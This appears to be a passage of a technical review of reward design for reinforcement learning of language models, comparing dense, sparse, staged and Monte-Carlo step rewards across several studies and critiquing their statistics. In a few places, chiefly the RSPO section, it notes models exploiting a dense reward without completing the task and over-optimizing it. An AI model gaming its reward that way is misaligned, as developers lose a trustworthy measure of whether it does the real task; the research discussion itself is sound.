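For the 8-billion-parameter model, starting with a dense reward clearly worked better than using the sparse reward alone. All five runs with the sparse reward collapsed, as did three of the five with the semi-sparse reward, while the staged runs averaged 27.1%. Keeping the dense reward throughout did better still, averaging 39.9%. The intervals for the staged and dense runs overlap slightly, so the size of this advantage is uncertain. The staged runs may also have switched from the dense reward too early, after only a fifth of the training.

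With the larger model, the staged runs had the highest average, but Zhu and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the rewards. Their best results came from longer training on the dense reward alone. The 8-billion-parameter model reached 56.4% in runs of up to 3,000 steps, and the 32-billion-parameter model reached 56.9% in runs of up to 2,000 steps.

Wu, Sun and colleagues conclude that smaller models benefit from stages, while larger ones do better with a constant dense reward. Zhu and colleagues' averages show the opposite, with staged runs scoring below dense ones for the smaller model and above them for the larger one. Wu, Sun and colleagues' own evidence is also weak. The staged reward leads the next best by 1.1 percentage points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1.7 for the 3-billion-parameter model, but the standard error of such a difference on 1,000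 queries is about 2. The staged reward's 5.8-point deficit for the 7-billion-parameter model is too large to be test-set noise alone. But their table gives one figure per setting, so it doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, even averages over five runs were uncertain by 4 to 23 points, except where every run collapsed.

The sparse reward worked for a 1.5-billion-parameter model but failed completely for one with 8 billion, probably because their starting success rates differed. Fine-tuning had raised the smaller model's rate to 6.9%. If it had that chance of passing on every query, 44% of groups of eight attempts would contain both passes and failures, enough for the binary reward to work. The 8-billion-parameter model passed none of the test queries before training.

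Zhu and colleagues say that all their rewards have the same optimal policy. This is true for a model that can always pass, because a passing plan earns the maximum from each reward. For a weaker model, the behavior that scores highest can differ between rewards. A model that always satisfies every commonsense rule and 80% of the requests earns 2.8 of the dense reward's 5 points but never passes. A model that passes half the time and otherwise gets the format wrong earns 2.5 on average.

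The choice of reward also affected other skills. Wu, Sun and colleagues gave the trained models a Wikipedia search tool and tested them on seven question-answering sets. These are the average scores:

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Dense | Semi-sparse | Sparse | Staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 11.5% | 24.3% | 25.6% | 21.8% | 16.9% |
| 3 billion parameters | 30.7% | 31.6% | 34.2% | 31.6% | 35.0% |
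| 7 billion parameters | 41.9% | 36.7% | 42.9% | 38.7% | 41.1% |

Of the four rewards, the staged reward gave the 1.5-billion-parameter model its best travel plans but its lowest question-answering score. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the dense reward produced the best travel plans but lowered the question-answering score by 5.2 points. Wu, Sun and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the travel task. The semi-sparse reward ranked first or second on question answering at every model size.

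The difficulty of the training queries mattered much more than the choice of reward. With the staged reward, the 3-billion-parameter model passed 49.9% of test queries after training on a mix of easy, medium and hard ones, but only 25.9% after training on hard ones alone. After training on the mix, results for the four rewards differed by at most 3.3 points. Starting with partial credit did not make up for the lack of easier queries.

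### From partly correct to fully correct programs

The strongest result for a dense-first schedule comes from Sun and colleagues, who trained a model on robot-sorting puzzles from their DELTA benchmark. Training with the binary reward alone had failed on these puzzles. When they first rewarded the model for the share of tests it passed and then switched to the binary reward, its success rate jumped, but only about 450 steps after the switch. A developer who stopped the run 300 steps after the switch would have concluded that the schedule had failed.

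The way GRPO calculates advantages may explain why the switch helped. Suppose that, in a group of 16 programs, eight pass half the tests, seven pass 70% and one passes them all. If the reward is the share of tests passed, the correct program has an advantage of 2.76, while the seven that pass 70% have 0.59 each, for a larger total of 4.12. With the binary reward, the correct program has an advantage of 3.87 and every other program has −0.26. Groups with no correct program also stop producing updates after the switch, whereas the graded reward would keep reinforcing their best partial solutions.

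The warm-up did not work on PREPEND, a harder family of puzzles. The share of tests passed rose a little and leveled off, and the model never solved a puzzle. Partial credit can only help if it leads to an occasional full solution, and Sun and colleagues suggest that whether it does depends on the model's ability and the difficulty of the puzzles.

Training on easier puzzles sometimes replaced the dense reward. The model trained on basic puzzles, then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty, and then on the target puzzles, which involve finding patterns. It reached near-complete success on the target puzzles when the intermediate family involved matching color patterns, but not when it involved reading colors as binary numbers and comparing them. A dense reward removes the need to find a suitably related family.

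Sun and colleagues also tried to make the jump happen sooner. When a puzzle came up again, they added up to three of the model's earlier successful solutions to the group. This led to an earlier jump, but the model then improved more slowly. Showing the model its failed test cases and letting it continue also led to an earlier jump, but made training less stable. They report that a short warm-up makes training faster and smoother even when the model already has a small success rate. In a separate experiment on programs that simulate bouncing balls, however, a model that could already solve some basic problems made a similar jump around step 200 with the binary reward alone.

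On ordinary programming problems, many of which their model could already solve, Li and colleagues found almost no benefit from the same kind of switch. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B for 768 steps with GRPO:

| Reward | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Binary throughout | 40.6% | 57.6% |
| Share of tests throughout | 40.9% | 55.6% |
| Share of tests for 256 steps, then binary | 40.6% | 57.8% |

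Results with the switch were within 0.2 points of those with the binary reward. Pass@16 was about 2 points higher than when the share of tests was the reward throughout. The binary phase might have restored some coverage, but the difference is about nine problems out of 403 and could easily be chance.

### Schedules that respond to progress

In the schedules so far, the developer chose in advance the steps at which the weights change. Those steps are hard to choose, because 100 steps of partial credit were enough for the DELTA puzzles but possibly too few for the 8-billion-parameter travel planner. A program could instead count the groups that contain both correct and incorrect completions, and shift to the binary reward once there are enough of them to learn from.

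*SPARD* (2026) automatically adjusts the weights of several rewards, giving more weight to those on which the model is making reliable progress and less to those that have leveled off. With a binary and a dense reward, such a rule would tend to favor the dense one at first, because a binary reward stuck at zero shows no progress. But it might also drop the binary reward too early. On the DELTA puzzles, the success rate stayed below 1% for hundreds of steps before it jumped, and a rule based on recent gains could treat that period as a plateau.

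*Make Sparse Rewards Count* (2026) gives extra weight to the sparser of its two rewards, which are for correctness and for staying within a length limit. A dense-first schedule does the opposite, but it has a different purpose. Here both rewards are goals in themselves, so neither is a temporary substitute for the other.

To check whether the benefit came only from a larger weight on length, the researchers also trained with fixed weights of 5 on length and 1 on correctness. In one version of the method, the adaptive weights gave 48.0% accuracy with 4.2% of answers over the length limit, compared with 46.8% and 3.1% for the fixed weights. In the other, accuracy was 46.7% with adaptive weights and 46.0% with fixed ones, and about 0.9% of answers were too long in both cases. These differences are small, and a fixed weight of 2 or 3 on length might have eliminated them.

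### Separating timing from the choice of weight

A schedule changes both the timing of the rewards and their average weights. A developer could isolate the effect of timing by comparing the schedule with a constant mixture that has the same average weights, using several random seeds. For Sahoo's schedules, that mixture would have a constant w of 0.5. Zhu and colleagues' dense reward is roughly a constant mixture, since it includes a point for passing. It did better than the staged reward for one model and slightly worse for the other.

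The choice of fixed weights can matter a great deal. *SCRIBE* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with four fixed mixtures of a process reward and an outcome reward, with the two weights adding up to 1. It tested the trained models on MATH500, the 2025 AIME and BFCL, a benchmark for calling software tools.

| Weight of the process reward | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 92.1% | 95.8% | 91.0% | 82.7% |
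| AIME 2025 | 51.7% | 63.3% | 51.7% | 33.4% |
| BFCL | 33.3% | 51.3% | 36.1% | 29.9% |

If a developer compared a schedule only with the constant weight of 0.7, the schedule could score 13 points higher on MATH500 just because it spends more of the run near 0.3. The peak at 0.3 is surprisingly sharp, especially on BFCL, so variation between runs may account for part of it.

Changing a reward over time can also make a bad reward worse. *ToolRL* (2025) trained models to call tools and tried adding a reward for longer reasoning, with a target length that was either fixed or adapted during training. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored 46.2% on BFCL without any length reward, 33.2% with the fixed one and 28.5% with the changing one. The other two models also scored lower with the changing reward than with the fixed one, by 0.7 and 1.8 points. Neither version of the length reward helped the Qwen models.

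A temporary reward can have lasting effects on behavior. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares three ways of training a model to use image tools. With a reward for correct answers only, the model made about one tool call per problem. Rewarding tool use alongside accuracy throughout training raised this only modestly. When the model trained first on tool use and then on accuracy alone, it kept making about three to five calls per problem, although they no longer earned a reward. Using the two rewards in sequence rather than together clearly changed how often the model used tools, but the number of calls does not measure whether its answers were better.

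## Dense rewards in a separate training stage

Developers can change the reward weights on a schedule within one run, or they can use the rewards in separate stages, first a dense reward to guide what the model tries and then a binary reward to set the final objective. The dense reward only has to lead the model to some correct solutions. Overrating a useless approach at first is acceptable, because the binary reward later ranks that approach below one that works.

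The binary reward in the later stage cannot correct every problem. If the first stage leaves the success rate at zero, as it did for the suppressed models that Clay and colleagues trained, there are no successes to reinforce. The reward also does not consistently discourage habits that do not affect correctness, such as unnecessary tool calls.

Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) propose a dense reward that developers could keep until the end of training in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*. They list the intermediate results in a reference solution, and each segment of an attempt earns a point for every new result it reaches. Reaching the final answer earns all the points, so an attempt that skips intermediate results isn't penalized. On very hard mathematics problems, training with this reward improved the model, while training with the binary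 reward did not.

The paper proves that the two rewards have the same optimal policies if some policy always reaches the answer. For a weaker model, the dense reward can still favor an approach that gets close to the answer but never reaches it, as other forms of partial credit can.

### ExpRL: scoring attempts against a hidden solution

In *ExpRL*, Xiang, Setlur and colleagues (2026) tested a first training stage with dense rewards on mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed to solve in 64 attempts each. Sixty-four failures are consistent with a success rate of up to about 5%, so the model could probably still earn the binary reward on some of these problems.

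The first stage lasted 230 steps, with ten attempts per problem. A copy of the starting model compared each attempt with a reference solution and scored it from 1 to 5, and the score was then rescaled to between 0 and 1. The model being trained saw only the problem. The second stage used the same problems for 500 steps, with a binary reward for the final answer and no reference solutions.

The first stage has two variants. The graded variant gives each attempt one score and trains with GRPO. The step-level variant cuts the attempt at the headings the model writes between steps, and the judge scores the text up to each cut. After the first step, each step's advantage is the change in score since the previous step. The first step's advantage is its score minus the final score, which keeps it on a similar scale to the others.

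Oddly, training with this formula can discourage the first step of a successful attempt and reinforce the first step of a failed one. If the scores in a successful attempt rise from 0.25 to 0.5 and then 1, the advantages are −0.75, 0.25 and 0.5. If the scores in a failed attempt fall from 0.5 to 0.25 and then 0, the advantages are 0.5, −0.25 and −0.25. The advantages of every attempt add up to zero. Two other formulas, one of which compares each score with the group's average, gave similar results after the first stage, so the gains probably don't depend on exactly how the method divides credit between steps.

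The published instructions to the judge add some uncertainty because they are for rating a single step, although in the description of the method the judge scores all the text so far. If the judge received only single steps, the differences between its scores would not measure progress.

Xiang and colleagues compared both variants with three other first stages. One used the binary reward from the start, and another fine-tuned the model to imitate the reference solutions. The third, self-distillation, trained the model to match the token probabilities of a copy of itself that could see the reference solution. All five then went through the same binary stage. The table shows final accuracy on single attempts.

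| First stage | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | HMMT | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no training in either stage | 46.5% | 51.4% | 40.6% | 31.4% |
| Imitating reference solutions | 26.6% | 30.3% | 20.1% | 21.8% |
| Binary reward | 56.0% | 58.8% | 42.9% | 35.3% |
| Self-distillation | 55.6% | 58.4% | 46.1% | 35.2% |
| ExpRL, graded | 59.1% | 61.7% | 49.1% | 37.9% |
| ExpRL, step-level | 58.1% | 63.4% | 48.1% | 35.7% |

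Both ExpRL variants beat the binary-reward baseline on all four tests. Averaged over the tests, the graded variant led by 3.7 percentage points and the step-level variant by 3.1. Their leads after the first stage alone were 2.4 and 2.6 points, so the baseline did not catch up when every model then trained on the binary reward. This supports the claim that the dense stage provides a better starting point.

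The size of the benefit is uncertain. The step-level variant's 4.7-point lead on AIME 2026 amounts to about one and a half problems out of 30. Xiang and colleagues sampled 128 answers per problem, which makes each model's score precise, but they report only one training run per method. ExpRL also used reference solutions and many calls to a judge, which the binary reward doesn't require. Self-distillation is a fairer comparison for ExpRL in this respect because it uses the same reference solutions, and its average score was about the same as the binary reward's.

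The experiment does not test whether the rewards need separate stages, because Xiang and colleagues did not train a model on the graded reward for all 730 steps or on a constant mixture of the two rewards. Either approach might have worked as well as separate stages.

### Coverage and entropy after the first stage

Xiang and colleagues designed the first stage to increase coverage, and they use pass@16 as a measure of it. These are the pass@16 results before the binary stage:

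| First stage | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | HMMT | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 72.3% | 80.3% | 68.4% | 52.7% |
| Binary reward | 76.4% | 77.6% | 67.6% | 54.6% |
| ExpRL, graded | 77.3% | 81.0% | 69.8% | 55.7% |
| ExpRL, step-level | 74.3% | 81.1% | 71.5% | 54.3% |

The graded variant scored 0.9 to 3.5 points higher than the binary reward on every test. The step-level variant scored higher on two tests and lower on the other two. On AIME 2026, both variants raised pass@1 by about 6 points over the starting model but raised pass@16 by less than 1 point. The first stage mostly made the model more reliable there on problems it could already solve.

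Entropy fell fastest with the binary reward. It stayed higher with both ExpRL variants, and the graded variant's entropy rose late in the stage. The step-level variant found first solutions to the training problems fastest. However, self-distillation also kept entropy high without matching ExpRL's accuracy, so higher entropy alone does not explain the gains. The graded runs also used a slightly looser upper clipping limit, which let one update raise a token's probability further and may have helped preserve entropy.

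Another problem with the step-level variant was that many of the model's attempts contained only one step or none after training, whereas 98.3% had contained at least one step heading before. If an attempt has one step, its first score is also its final score, so its advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from it. Xiang and colleagues blame the length limit, because any attempt over 16,384 tokens earned 0. The number of steps still varied in a run without the limit, but that run also used a different model.

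### How much the judge depends on the reference

Xiang and colleagues tested how well the judge's scores separated correct attempts from incorrect ones. They counted an error when an incorrect attempt scored 4 or 5 or a correct one scored 3 or lower, then averaged the error rates for the two groups. Guessing would give about 50%. The table shows the results for mathematics.

| Judge | Correct reference | No reference | Reference for another problem |
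|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 48.6% | 48.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 17.8% | 39.2% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.8% | 36.0% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 18.2% | 38.5% | 50.2% |

The smallest judge was useless, but above 4 billion parameters, having the right reference mattered far more than the judge's size. This is encouraging for developers who want to train a large model with a small judge.

This result is weaker evidence that the judge can recognize partial progress. A reference solution contains the final answer, so a judge could reduce its errors just by comparing answers, which the binary check already does. A dense first stage needs a judge that can rank failed attempts. Xiang and colleagues tested something closer to this. They cut solutions off partway, generated 32 continuations from each cut, and compared the success rates with the judge's scores. The scores for these partial solutions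 broadly followed the success rates but were noisier than the scores for complete attempts.

### The coding exception

In another experiment, Xiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 4,001 mathematics, science and programming problems, with the 4-billion-parameter model as judge. They ran only the first stage, for 270 steps, and tested only the graded variant of ExpRL.

| Training | Mathematics, pass@1 | Science, pass@1 | Programming, pass@1 | Programming, pass@4 |
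|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4% | 41.8% | 36.5% | 43.8% |
| Binary reward | 24.9% | 46.9% | 55.0% | 64.1% |
| Self-distillation | 17.4% | 42.7% | 43.0% | 56.5% |
| ExpRL, graded | 31.0% | 48.9% | 41.9% | 48.8% |

ExpRL did best in mathematics and science, but the binary reward scored 13 points higher in programming. The judge was fairly good at recognizing correct programs. Its error rate was 9.7% with the reference program and 8.2% without it, lower than in mathematics. Xiang and colleagues suggest that a reference program is a poor guide to partial progress, since correct programs can look very different from each other and an incomplete one may not run.

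The model could also already solve over a third of the programming test problems, so the binary reward provided more signal. This fits other experiments, in which dense rewards help most when successes are rare. The experiment had no second stage, so it does not show whether later binary training would have closed the gap. It does suggest starting with the binary reward when running the code gives frequent and reliable feedback.

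### Rewarding similarity to an expert's next step

Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, make the first stage easier by asking for only one step at a time. They took 1,000 hard mathematics problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1, and turned each solution into several exercises. In each exercise, the model sees the problem and the expert's earlier steps, thinks freely, and then writes the next step. The reward compares this step with the expert's:

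R = 2M / T

M is the amount of matching text and T is the combined length of the two steps. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1. The model's thinking is not scored. Each exercise has a separate reward, so the model can learn from step five without first finding steps one to four.

Textual similarity is a crude measure of mathematical progress, since a wrong step can score higher than a correct one. If the expert writes "x = 4" and the model writes "x = 5", four of the five characters match and the reward is 0.8. The equivalent "4 = x" gets only 0.6. Such reversals are less extreme with longer steps, but the reward is still higher for the expert's wording than for a different correct approach. A later binary stage is useful because it rewards any correct solution.

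Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and averaged seven scores from four mathematics tests:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 24.6% |
| Imitating the expert's full reasoning | 16.6% |
| Binary reward only | 24.5% |
| Similarity of the whole solution | 25.9% |
| Similarity of each step | 27.6% |
| Similarity of each step, then binary reward | 28.3% |

The 27.6% appears to be a mistake, because the seven scores listed for that run average 26.9% and the other averages in the table are correct. Using 26.9%, the advantage of scoring each step instead of the whole solution is 1.0 points, not 1.7. The binary stage then adds 1.4 points, mostly because the model solved three more of the 40 AMC23 problems when it always chose its most likely token. With 32 random samples per problem, accuracy on AMC23 rose by only 0.6 points.

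For the step rewards to work, Deng and colleagues also had to discard groups in which all the similarity scores were nearly the same. Without this filter, the average was 24.7%, no better than before training, probably because GRPO's division by the standard deviation amplified tiny differences in wording.

A smaller model with 3 billion parameters scored 19.5% with the two-stage method, 17.7% with the binary reward and 16.4% before training. Deng and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model on steps from 5,000 expert attempts to fix software. When given the files to edit, the model fixed 14.8% of the test issues, up from 5.8%. That experiment had no binary stage, so it shows only that the step rewards can teach a useful skill.

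### Keeping the dense reward away from the final model

In ExpRL and Deng and colleagues' method, the final model has itself trained on the dense reward. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RSPO*, avoid this by training a temporary copy. Their method repeats the following loop:

1. Copy the agent and train the copy on a dense reward for three steps.
2. Let the copy attempt 28 tasks, eight times each.
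3. Replace the dense rewards for these attempts with the actual task outcomes.
4. Train the original agent on outcomes for three steps, taking seven eighths of each batch from its own new attempts and one eighth from the copy's best attempts.
5. Discard the copy and its attempts.

Attempts in which the copy exploits the dense reward without completing the task get low outcome rewards, so they are unlikely to enter the batch. If the copy finds a solution the original agent rarely tries, the original can learn from it directly. Because the copy assigns different probabilities to actions than the original does, the program adjusts the clipping range for the copy's attempts.

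The dense reward comes from a 3-billion-parameter model that scores each step and is trained so that its scores add up to the final outcome. The runs with GRPO and GiGPO, a related algorithm for agents that act over many turns, add the scores into one number per attempt. Only the PPO runs use the scores as step-level rewards.

Liu, Guo and colleagues tested the method on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online store. The table gives success rates for each algorithm with and without RSPO, averaged over three random seeds.

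| Model and algorithm | ALFWorld, without | ALFWorld, with | WebShop, without | WebShop, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, GRPO | 69.0% | 74.7% | 65.1% | 70.6% |
| 1.5 billion, GiGPO | 88.8% | 90.4% | 67.4% | 75.3% |
| 1.5 billion, PPO | 68.0% | 76.6% | 57.3% | 69.3% |
| 7 billion, GRPO | 78.4% | 80.2% | 68.5% | 75.0% |
| 7 billion, GiGPO | 92.4% | 95.3% | 75.3% | 77.3% |
| 7 billion, PPO | 80.7% | 83.1% | 70.6% | 74.0% |

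The success rate rose in all twelve comparisons. Many of the individual gains are no larger than the variation between seeds, but the rate would rarely rise in all twelve by chance.

The comparison gives RSPO more training, however. Every run lasts 150 steps, but Liu, Guo and colleagues count only the final agent's steps. In each loop with GRPO, the copy makes 336 attempts while training and another 224 for the original agent to borrow. The original makes 336 of its own, for a total of 896, compared with 384 for three steps of ordinary GRPO. RSPO therefore uses about 2.3 times as many attempts and twice as many updates, in addition to training the reward model.

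One of their ablations on WebShop partly addresses this. They trained the copy on task outcomes instead of the dense reward and kept everything else the same. The success rate was 64.1%, compared with 70.6% for RSPO and 65.1% for GRPO. So the extra attempts did not help by themselves, and the dense reward probably made the difference. But they did not run ordinary GRPO for 2.3 times as many steps, which is the alternative a developer with the same budget would consider.

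Success depended heavily on which attempts the agent borrowed. Choosing the copy's attempts at random gave a success rate of only 12.8%, probably because most early attempts fail and many failures from a different model destabilize training. Borrowing from the agent's own earlier attempts gave 57.0%, so reusing old data was not an adequate replacement for the copy.

Too much influence from the copy also removed the benefit. In a separate set of runs, GRPO reached 61.7% and RSPO 66.4%. Raising the borrowed share from one eighth to one quarter lowered RSPO's result to 54.7%, and training the copy for five or ten steps per loop brought it back to 61.7%. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to the dense reward reduced RSPO's result to 60.9%. An agent trained on the dense reward alone improved at first, then got worse even as that reward kept rising, so the copy's training has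 to stop early enough for it to remain useful.

Liu, Guo and colleagues also report that the agent returned to identical states less often with RSPO than with GRPO, with 623 repeats compared with 1,167 near the end of training. They interpret this as broader exploration, but an agent that completes more tasks also spends less time revisiting the same states.

### Starting with the binary reward on a stronger model

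Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, recommend the reverse order, which they call a sparse-to-dense principle. They want to make a small model as accurate as possible with a limited number of problems that have checkable answers. They first use those problems to train a larger teacher with the binary reward, and then use the teacher to train the small model, or student, token by token.

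The teaching has two parts. First, the student learns to match the teacher's token probabilities on solutions the teacher wrote. Then the student writes its own solutions, and each token earns a reward proportional to

log(teacher's probability / student's probability)

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5, the logarithm is 0.59 when the teacher gives it 0.9 and −1.61 when the teacher gives it 0.1. An unprepared student writes many tokens to which the teacher assigns very low probabilities, which produces large and noisy penalties. The first part reduces this problem, and leaving it out lowered accuracy on MATH500 by 1.7 points. Xiang and colleagues saw a similar mismatch in self-distillation, where the copy given the reference began far from the model it was teaching.

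The student in the main experiments was Qwen3-1.7B:

| Training of the student | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Binary reward | 75.9% | 19.8% |
| Binary reward, about four times the compute | 76.1% | 20.1% |
| Taught by the original 8B model | 71.5% | 15.0% |
| Taught by a 1.7B model trained on the binary reward | 76.5% | 20.6% |
| Taught by an 8B model trained on the binary reward | 79.3% | 25.2% |

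The benefit of the dense signal depended on the teacher that supplied it. Training the student with the original 8B model as teacher worked less well than training it on the binary reward, and a teacher of the student's own size barely helped. The student improved substantially only when the teacher was both larger and trained on the binary reward. The original teacher, the binary reward and the trained teacher ranked in the same order with Llama models in mathematics and Qwen2.5 models in programming.

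Sang and colleagues state that their claim concerns labeled problems, not compute. Training the student through the 8B teacher takes about four times as much computing time as training it directly, plus 1.5 million solutions from the teacher. Giving the direct run four times the compute helped very little, so longer training alone does not explain the teacher's advantage. The reported errors cover only the choice of test problems, not variation between training runs.

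They also tested a final binary stage for the student. After teaching with half of the problems, the student's MATH500 accuracy was 75.4%. Training on the binary reward with the other half raised it to 78.5%, while repeating the first half gave only 75.7%. The student went through a dense stage and then a binary one, as in ExpRL.

The two orders suit different situations. ExpRL is for a model that cannot yet solve the training problems and has no stronger teacher, only reference solutions and a judge. Sang and colleagues start with a larger model that can find solutions using the binary reward, and study how to transfer its ability to a smaller one. Their dense reward measures agreement with the larger model, so it cannot help that model find its first solutions. A developer could use ExpRL to start training the large model and Sang and colleagues' method to teach the small one, but neither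 team tested that combination.

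## Step-level rewards at equal compute

Most comparisons between dense and binary rewards train with both for the same number of steps. This favors the dense reward, because the extra compute it uses could instead go to more training with the binary reward. ExpRL's dense-reward runs, for example, made many calls to a judge that the binary runs didn't need. The extra compute matters most for step-level rewards estimated by sampling, which can require generating ten times as much text as the completions they score.

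### How a Monte-Carlo step reward works

A Monte-Carlo reward estimates the value of each step by random sampling. The training program cuts a completion at several points and has the current model finish it several times from each cut. The share of continuations that reach the correct answer estimates the chance of success from that point. Each segment's credit is the change in this estimate from its start to its end.

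Suppose the model solves a problem half the time, and one of its wrong completions has six segments. The program samples four continuations from each of the five cuts between segments.

| | Prompt | Cut 1 | Cut 2 | Cut 3 | Cut 4 | Cut 5 | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct continuations | | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | |
| Estimated chance of success | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
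| Credit for the segment ending here | | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.50 | −0.25 | 0 |

GRPO with a binary reward would penalize all six segments equally. The Monte-Carlo reward reinforces the third and penalizes the fourth most. The segment rewards add up to the final reward minus the starting chance of success, so the model can't raise the total by padding. Every score comes from the verifier, so there is also no reward model to exploit.

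*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) points out that using these changes as advantages gives the correct update on average, even with one continuation per cut. The binary reward gives the same average update, so the benefit must come from less noise.

That benefit requires generating many more tokens. With five evenly spaced cuts, a continuation is on average half as long as the completion. Four continuations from each cut therefore use as many tokens in total as ten full completions, which is 91% of all the text the model generates. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the same share in practice in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* The program discards the continuations after scoring them.

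### Equal updates, equal tokens and equal time

Singh and colleagues trained six models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters in a total of 1,668 runs. They wrote down the hypotheses and main comparisons of each study before running it, but in their own files rather than a public registry. The training problems came from MATH, a set of competition problems, and had numerical answers. Each update used eight completions for each of eight problems. To measure accuracy, they sampled eight answers to each of 200 test problems.

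With a budget of 12.25 million generated tokens, GRPO trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for 584 updates using only the binary reward and for 50 updates with an added Monte-Carlo reward. The run with the added reward scored 1.5 percentage points higher than the binary-only run after the same number of updates, but 14.3 points lower after the same number of tokens.

Token counts overstate the difference in running time, because software can generate many Monte-Carlo continuations in parallel and the model never trains on them. The Monte-Carlo run used up its tokens in 0.14 hours, and the binary run used up its tokens in 0.43 hours. When Singh and colleagues compared the two after 0.14 hours, the binary reward led by 7.8 points.

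They then tried fewer continuations, using twelve new random seeds. The last three columns show the accuracy of the Monte-Carlo reward minus that of the binary reward, in percentage points.

| Continuations per cut | Share of tokens spent on them | Updates within the budget | Equal updates | Equal tokens | Equal time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 91% | 50 | +1.0 | −14.9 | −7.8 |
| 2 | 83% | 92 | +1.8 | −11.2 | −5.1 |
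| 1 | 70% | 163 | +1.4 | −6.8 | −2.2 |

Using fewer continuations reduced the deficit and made each update barely worse. Even with four continuations per cut, their randomness contributed only about 4% of the update's average squared size, so sampling more removes little noise.

The 14-point deficit exaggerates the disadvantage in two ways. Completions were limited to 380 tokens, and before training this limit truncated 73% of the model's answers. The model partly learned to finish within the limit, and a run with more updates had more chances to learn this. At the end of the budget, the limit still truncated 67% of answers with four continuations per cut, compared with 22% for the binary reward. With a limit of 768 tokens, the deficit shrank to 6.6 points. The comparison also ends early in the Monte-Carlo run's training, because Singh and colleagues set the budget so that this run would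 make about 50 updates.

However, the deficit appeared on more than one model and dataset. At equal tokens, the Monte-Carlo reward trailed by 8.0 to 10.0 points on three Qwen3 models, with three seeds each, and by 9.8 points on grade-school mathematics.

A further study addressed the short training. It used 768-token completions and let each dense-reward run continue for at least as long as the binary run needed to use up its tokens. One variant, modeled on VinePPO, used the changes in estimated success as advantages and made four updates per batch. Another also trained on the continuations instead of discarding them. These are the differences from the binary reward at equal training time, over eight seeds:

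| Dense reward | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Four continuations per cut | −3.3 | −4.3 to −2.4 |
| One continuation per cut | −1.1 | −2.8 to +0.5 |
| VinePPO-style | −1.1 | −1.7 to −0.4 |
| Training on the continuations too | −5.2 | −6.3 to −4.1 |

None of the four step-level rewards did better than the binary reward. The two that needed the least extra compute came close enough that they might be harmless. With one continuation per cut, the model needed about 25% more time to reach the accuracy the binary run had at the point of comparison.

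### Predicting success instead of sampling it

A critic trained to predict the chance of success removes the need to generate continuations. For their critic, Singh and colleagues used a simple regression on the model's internal activations and refitted it on earlier completions before each update. In one version, they credited each segment with the change in predicted success. In the other, they subtracted the prediction from the final reward.

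Over 24 seeds, the first version finished 0.4 points behind the binary reward at equal tokens, and the second finished 0.7 points ahead. Fitting the critic increased training time by almost a quarter, and at equal training time the two versions trailed the binary reward by 1.2 and 0.7 points.

The critic was not very accurate. Its mean squared error was 0.057, compared with 0.076 for always guessing the average and 0.010 for estimating from four continuations. A better critic might help more, but it would probably need more compute.

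Singh and colleagues also tested whether a developer could predict these results without training. They estimated how much each reward's update would improve accuracy from the update's direction and noise. With four continuations per cut, an update was 1.56 times as efficient as the binary reward's, but only 0.145 times as efficient per token. The estimates put the three Monte-Carlo rewards in the correct order. But the accuracies predicted from them were 0.8 to 1.8 points too high for all five rewards, including the two critics, and errors of that size could hide the gain a developer is looking for.

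### The right direction with too much weight

In a separate experiment, Singh and colleagues varied the weight of the Monte-Carlo reward. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for 32 updates and compared the runs at equal updates, without counting the compute used for the continuations. They added the weighted step scores after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the weight did not cancel in uniform groups.

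With weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, accuracy was equivalent to the binary reward's within 3 points, so a small gain or loss is still possible. With a weight of 5, accuracy fell from 25% to 12% during training and ended 12.4 points below the binary reward's, while entropy rose from 0.21 to 0.58. At the lower weights, entropy stayed between 0.18 and 0.20.

Singh and colleagues' measurements do not support a misleading reward as the explanation for the fall in accuracy at a weight of 5. They estimated from separate samples which change to the model's parameters would most increase accuracy, then compared its direction with that of the Monte-Carlo update. The comparison used only the part of each that GRPO could not produce by weighting whole completions. They measured similarity by the cosine, which is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. Before training, it averaged 0.84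 for the Monte-Carlo reward and about 0 when they shuffled the scores within each completion. In the runs with a weight of 5, it stayed between 0.97 and 1.00 while accuracy fell. Completion length stayed within 1% of the low-weight runs, so the model was not padding its completions.

Accurate step scores are therefore not enough for stability. An update's direction describes only the effect of a very small change, and a model can move too far in a direction that was initially right. With the high weight, the KL divergence from the starting model was about 30 times as large as with the low weights. Singh and colleagues see this as a sign of over-optimizing the reward.

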